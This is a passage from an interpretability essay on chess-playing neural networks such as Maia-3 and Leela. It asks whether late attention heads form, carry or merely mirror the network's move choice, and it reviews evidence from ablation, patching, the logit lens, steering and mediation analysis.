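The new labels could change the groups considerably. Because Litman excluded blunders, many of his "bad" quiet moves may be sound moves that people seldom play. In a calm position with 30 legal moves, most will have a probability below 2%, though an engine may rate several of these almost as highly as its first choice.

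The network's own labels also depend on the rating input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses positions where Maia-2, Maia-3's predecessor, selects the optimal move at its highest skill setting. It then retrains only the output layer to produce the same move from the network's states at lower settings. A move labelled good at one setting may therefore not be labelled good at another. Litman used only high ratings, where Maia-3's preferences should be closer to an engine's.

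To separate quality from preference, we need knight moves on which the engine and the network disagree, but choosing them by the policy would bring the selection problem back. We could instead rank the moves using the network with L5H5 removed. This selects on b instead of a + b, so if a and b are unrelated, the head's average contribution stays the same whichever moves we choose. Comparing two moves of the same knight in the same position would also cancel anything the head adds to all of that knight's moves.

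### Untested parts of the head

Litman removed the head's entire output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the knight-shaped pattern is responsible for the effect. He says he hasn't tested the geometric and dot-product parts separately. A researcher could flatten the GAB map for L5H5 alone, leave the dot-product scores in place and repeat the tests on forks and pointless moves. If the effects survived, the knight shape would be largely incidental to them.

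One reason to check is that Litman mentions another GAB pattern that looks just like a bishop's move but is unrelated to where bishop moves become visible with the logit lens.

Mean ablation would be another useful test. If it boosted pointless moves as much as removing the head completely does, the suppression would have to come from the part of the head's output that varies with the position.

Litman also describes the head as exclusive to knights and says removing it leaves the moves of other pieces unchanged. His figures support this only for pawns. Bishops, rooks, queens and kings would need the same test, ideally with ordinary moves as well as forks.

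These findings come from forum posts by one author about one head in the smallest model. Litman warns that the larger models may organise the same information differently. In the 23-million-parameter model, he found another knight-pattern head, L5H2, whose effect on forks grows with the rating input. He hasn't reported whether it suppresses pointless moves, and he leaves the role of heads that suppress moves to future work.

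No one appears to have published an independent replication or detailed critique of the L5H5 study. Commenters on *Watch a chess transformer think* (2026), Litman's post about a companion app, asked what he had learned from the app, how he compared the logits of separate threats, and where to find a missing code repository. His software is now public and includes a notebook that repeats the ablation on a small sample of forks, so other researchers could run most of the missing tests without building new tools.

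## Do late layers make the decision or repeat it?

L5H5 is in the sixth of the smallest Maia-3 model's eight layers, so five layers have processed the position before it runs. By then, the states of the squares may contain an early version of the network's choice. A later head can closely match the chosen move by responding to that early version, without having helped to choose the move.

### How a head can match a choice it didn't make

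Return to the knight on d4, which the network moves to e6 with a probability of 70% and to c6 with a probability of 5%. Suppose earlier layers have marked the promising squares by adding a fixed direction to their states, and let s_j be the strength of the mark on square j. If a later head's key matrix picks up this direction and little else, its attention weights are:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta s_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\beta s_k)}$$

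When β = 1 and the mark is 2.64 stronger on e6 than on c6, the head gives e6 14 times as much attention as c6, the same ratio as in the policy. But the marks already contained the comparison between the two moves, so the head didn't make it.

This head would pass every test of preference based only on its attention pattern. It meets the earlier definition of "preference-like" because that definition depends on what a measurement varies with, not on where the preference comes from.

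The weights in the formula don't depend on the querying square i, so all 64 squares would attend to e6. Monroe and colleagues found something similar in Maia-3, where the dot-product scores are nearly the same for every querying square in a position. This is consistent with heads that read marks, but the marks could represent valuable pieces or tactical facts just as easily as the network's choice.

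The policy head scores pairs of squares much as an attention head does, with the starting square as the query and the destination as the key. If we masked the illegal moves and applied a softmax to its row for d4, e6 would get 87.5% of the weight. No attention head could match the network's move preferences more closely, because the policy head's scores define those preferences.

Yet the policy head does little of the work of choosing, because it reads only the final states of the move's two squares. Sandmann and colleagues connected Leela's policy head directly to the embedded input, with no transformer layers in between. The result played at 351 on their Elo scale, compared with 2268 for the full network. (This somewhat understates what a policy head could do alone, because training had adapted this one to the states that come out of the last layer.)

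### Carrying a decision and forming one

Removing the policy head would destroy all of the network's preferences, so an ablation study would rank it above every other component. Ablation also overstates the importance of late attention heads, though to a lesser degree. A late head can perform the last step in bringing information to a move's two squares, and removing that step does as much damage as removing the first. Late heads also have fewer layers after them to compensate for their removal, so their effects look larger than those of early heads.

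A large effect near the output is therefore compatible with at least three roles:

- **Forming** a preference means combining facts about the position into a ranking of moves that no earlier state contained.
- **Carrying** a preference means moving an existing ranking to where later components need it.
- **Amplifying** a preference means widening a gap that already exists. If e6 leads c6 by 1 logit, it is 2.7 times as probable. Doubling the lead makes it 7.4 times as probable, without changing which move comes first.

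The roles can overlap. Suppose one square's state encodes that a rook would give checkmate there, and a head copies this information to the target square of the knight move that makes the checkmate possible. The head has only moved information, but the preference for the knight move may first appear when that information arrives.

### Which squares matter at which depth

Jenner and colleagues traced this kind of movement in Leela by patching the residual stream, one square and one layer at a time, with states from a slightly altered board. They measured how much each patch lowered the log odds of the correct move.

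In the puzzle with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mating on h4, the original and altered inputs differ only on h6. As expected, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the late layers g6 dominates.

The averages over all puzzles show the same pattern. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged only 0.55, even though each was taken over about 60 squares. After layer 12, the first move's target square has the largest effect.

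The late result is weak evidence about where Leela decides, because one of the correct move's two squares has to matter at the end, whichever components chose the move. The layer 10 result is more informative because nothing in the policy head requires h4 to matter for a move to g6. It shows that information relevant to the choice is on another square before it reaches the move's own squares. L12H12 is one of the heads that transfer it.

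Jenner and colleagues found that Leela seems to store the information that distinguishes the correct move mainly on target squares, though they don't know why. The starting square is therefore a less likely place to find it. A head in layer 13 or 14 that attends to the first move's target may well be mirroring the decision, since that square already contains much of this information.

### Reading Leela's choice after every layer

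Patching shows where relevant information is, but not which move the network would choose at that depth. Sandmann and colleagues investigated this in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which they later revised and retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens, which needed some adapting because Leela rescales its residual stream after every step:

$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{LN}\big(a\,h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{LN}\big(a\,h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

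LN is LayerNorm, the rescaling step, and a is a constant of about 2.34. A state from layer 5 hasn't been through the later rescalings, so the policy head can't read it properly. To read the policy after layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set every later attention and feed-forward output to zero but kept the rescaling, recomputing its statistics for the shortened network. They also removed the constants that later LayerNorms add. Keeping those constants instead changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

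The policies from different depths then played each other from standard openings, with each policy always choosing its top-ranked move. Each played 6,400 games. Layers are numbered from 0, so the policy after layer 14 is that of the full network.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 4 | 908 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
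| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The late layers do more than repeat an earlier choice, since repeating it would add nothing. The last three layers account for 60% of the total gain, and the last one alone adds almost 600 points.

Move rankings also change late, as mentioned earlier. Sandmann and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of moves two rankings put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

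$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

On 10,000 positions from computer games, the median τ between the lens ranking and the final ranking was negative in the first layers and began to rise sharply around layer 12. The result was nearly identical for moves that reached the top five at any layer, so the low values don't come only from the network reordering bad moves.

In one puzzle, the winning knight check first leads after layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A losing queen check leads after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads with 52% after layer 12. The knight check then recovers to 49% after layer 13 and finishes at 88%. A layer 13 head that attended to the knight's target square couldn't be copying the leading move, because the rook move led after layer 12. The knight check was still second at that point, however, with 28%.

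In some positions, however, even early layers give the final move a probability of 60% to 80%. A late head that follows the choice in those positions could be copying a decision made earlier, so a test for mirroring should sort positions by how early the lens shows the final move.

The lens misses any information the policy head can't read. Until an attention head carries the information about h4 to the g6 square, the policy head can't use it to score the knight move. A jump in the lens at layer 12 could therefore mean either that layer 12 formed a preference or that it delivered information from elsewhere. The lens gives the latest depth at which the choice could have formed, but the choice may be implicit in earlier layers.

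The final layer gives a cleaner comparison because little comes after it. In 76.7% of 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, the policy after layer 13 already ranks the correct move first, so the final layer repeats that choice. It changes the top move in the other 23.3%. Even when the final layer repeats the choice, it often raises the move's probability. Across all 23,601 puzzles, the correct move's median probability rises from 47% after layer 13 to 80% after the final layer.

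### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

The last layers can also replace a correct choice with a wrong one, as in the 8,648 puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected. They also found such puzzles for four other Leela networks.

In some of these puzzles, the winning move may have ranked first by chance, since a puzzle qualifies if any one of many intermediate policies ranks it first. But the move often ranks first very late in the network, after layer 13 in 43.7% of the puzzles and after the last attention layer in 63.4%. Only the final feed-forward layer, with its rescaling, comes after that, so it is where the network overrides the solution in most of these puzzles.

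In one case, a winning rook sacrifice has a probability above 60% after every layer from 4 to 13, peaking at 88%. A safer rook check has 17% after layer 13. The final layer lowers the sacrifice to 12% and raises the check to 40%, a shift of about 2.5 logits between the two moves. Not all the reversals are this large. In a subset of 2,068 puzzles where the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, its median probability was only 39%, so a modest change in logits could displace it.

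In the 63.4% of puzzles where the solution survives the last attention layer, no head directly makes the final switch. But a feed-forward layer can't move information between squares, so heads may still have supplied the information behind the switch, such as a threat to Leela's own king. In the other 36.6%, about 3,200 puzzles, heads could have made the switch directly.

The 63.4% also needs a caveat because leaving out the last feed-forward layer is a drastic intervention. Its output is far larger than those of the earlier feed-forward layers, so the policy head may decode some of the resulting states incorrectly.

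#### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers favour safe moves. To test this, they used parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For each part c, they calculated how much a layer's policy π_ℓ would raise it on average, where s is the current position and s_m the position after move m:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

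Early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then calculated which change to the network's state would most alter each of these tendencies in the final policy, and added that change to all 64 squares. The best setting, at layer 13, made Leela's policy give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of lost puzzles.

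That is good evidence that the lost solutions remain available late in the network and that something related to caution suppresses them. It is weaker evidence that caution itself is responsible, because nearly all the solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, so a vector that favoured such moves would also help. Sandmann and colleagues found that vectors for concepts more closely tied to these moves tended to recover more lost puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But the vector for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than this relationship predicts.

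They acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the caution, that they ran the causal experiments on only one network, and that Stockfish's terms may not match Leela's concepts. Their network's unusual placement of LayerNorm could also contribute to the late changes.

Steering early in the network worked almost as well. Adding a vector after layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1%. In the 240 lost puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability changed little through the intermediate layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer, 12 layers after the intervention. A head in layer 2 could therefore influence the decision in the same way without containing any version of it.

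### A chess model that seems to settle earlier

*Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024), a study of another chess transformer, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It examines a 12-layer model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, which other researchers had trained to continue written records of human games. The model predicts a move in two steps, first the starting square and then the destination.

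Davis and Sukthankar applied the output stage to the model's state after each layer and compared the scores with the final ones. By layer 9, the median cosine similarity was 92%. They conclude that much of the computation is complete by then and that early layers already identify moves the final layer ranks highly.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. The model has 77 possible outputs, and only a few are legal at any point. Suppose 72 of them have a score of −5 at both depths. The five legal destinations have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the earlier depth, and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 at the end. The cosine similarity is:

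$$\frac{72 \times 25 + 35}{72 \times 25 + 55} \approx 0.99$$

The two sets of scores look almost identical even though the order of the legal moves has completely reversed, which would give a Kendall's τ of −1 over those moves. A high cosine similarity can therefore mean that the model has identified the legal moves but not yet selected one.

Their ranking results fit this explanation. Positions varied widely in whether a given layer's top move matched the final one, and the final top move typically emerged only in the last three layers. Leela's playing strength also rises most in its last three layers. The two models may therefore differ less than the main results suggest, although Davis and Sukthankar found that the final layer usually also rated the top moves from earlier layers well.

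Several real differences could also make this model settle earlier:

- **Positions.** The study covers only the first ten moves of each game, five by each player, where a few familiar replies are often enough. Leela's lost puzzles come from sharp positions in which the obvious move is wrong.
- **Training target.** The model predicts what people play, while Leela's network imitates the result of a search. Common human moves may be easier to find early than the best move.
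- **Architecture.** GPT-2 doesn't rescale its residual stream after every step. Sandmann and colleagues found that the rankings in GPT-2 language models approach the final ones almost steadily from layer to layer, but those models differ from Leela in both architecture and task.

Comparing the two models by Kendall's τ over legal moves, on the same openings, would remove the differences in measure and position. Neither paper reports this comparison.

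Averaging this model's attention patterns can also hide mirroring. Davis and Sukthankar averaged each head's pattern over 1,000 games and found regular stripes and grids, mostly in the first seven layers. Three heads in the last layer had diffuse averages, which they take as a sign that these heads depend heavily on the position. A head that follows the chosen move would also have a diffuse average, because the choice changes from game to game.

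### Tests that separate copying from causing

The most direct test of copying is to edit the network's state before a late head runs, so that the lens ranks knight to c6 above knight to e6 while the board stays the same. If the head's attention then moves from e6 to c6, the head depends on the choice or on something else the edit changed. An equally large edit that doesn't change the ranking would serve as a control.

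None of the three papers reports this test. Jenner and colleagues (using patching) and Sandmann and colleagues (using steering) both change the network's state upstream, but they measure the effect on the policy, not on later attention patterns. Steering at layer 2 would also be a poor way to run this test, since most of the change in the network's choice happens only in the final layer, after almost all the heads have run.

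A head whose output changes with the network's choice may still have no effect on that choice. A researcher can test this by repeating the upstream edit while keeping the head's output as it was before the edit. Suppose the edit normally lowers e6's lead over c6 by 3 logits. If the lead still falls by 2.9 with the head held fixed, the head merely repeats the choice. If it falls by only 0.5, most of the change passes through the head, which therefore carries the choice. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which Jenner and colleagues describe as similar to activation patching. Neither they nor Sandmann and colleagues report using mediation analysis to test whether a late head carries a choice.

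**Split direct from indirect effects.** A head's total effect on the policy is the sum of its direct effect and an indirect one, which comes from changing what later components do. Let g(a, b) be e6's lead over c6 when the head's output is a and the outputs of all later components are b. Use 1 for the intact run and 0 for the run with the head ablated. Then:

$$\underbrace{g(a_1, b_1) - g(a_0, b_0)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{g(a_1, b_1) - g(a_0, b_1)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{g(a_0, b_1) - g(a_0, b_0)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

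The middle run, with the head ablated and everything later frozen, never occurs naturally, so it has to be assembled from the other two. A head that supplies a fact for later layers to use would have a mostly indirect effect. A head that writes straight into a move's logit would have a mostly direct effect, but so would one that copies an existing mark from e6 to d4. The split between direct and indirect effects shows how a head's output reaches the policy, but the upstream edit is still needed to find out where the output's content came from.

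The ablation and patching results for Leela are total effects, which combine a head's direct effect on the output with its effect through later layers. The two could in principle be separated, because Sandmann and colleagues show how to write each square's final state as a sum of contributions from the input, the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and some constants. They use this sum to justify their version of the lens, not to measure individual heads. To measure an attention head's direct effect, a researcher would have to remove its contribution from the sum and run the policy head again, because the policy head isn't linear.

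In the lost puzzles, Leela plays a move other than the solution, so a head that copies the final choice should follow the move played. If a head follows the solution instead, it may be tracking the best line or copying an intermediate layer's choice. To separate these, a researcher could look at layer 14 heads in the 56.3% of lost puzzles where the solution is no longer the top move after layer 13. A head that still follows the solution there isn't copying the current top move.

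Sandmann and colleagues have run part of this test. They used puzzles where the solution ranked first after layer 13 and where patching showed that Leela used the solution's third move. In these puzzles, they cut the attention entry in L12H12 that links the solution's first and third moves. The solution lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries. The head therefore helps to produce or carry an intermediate choice that the final layer replaces. But they measured only the effect on the solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether L12H12 also supports the move that Leela plays. Cutting the corresponding entry for that move's best continuation, in the same puzzles, would test that.
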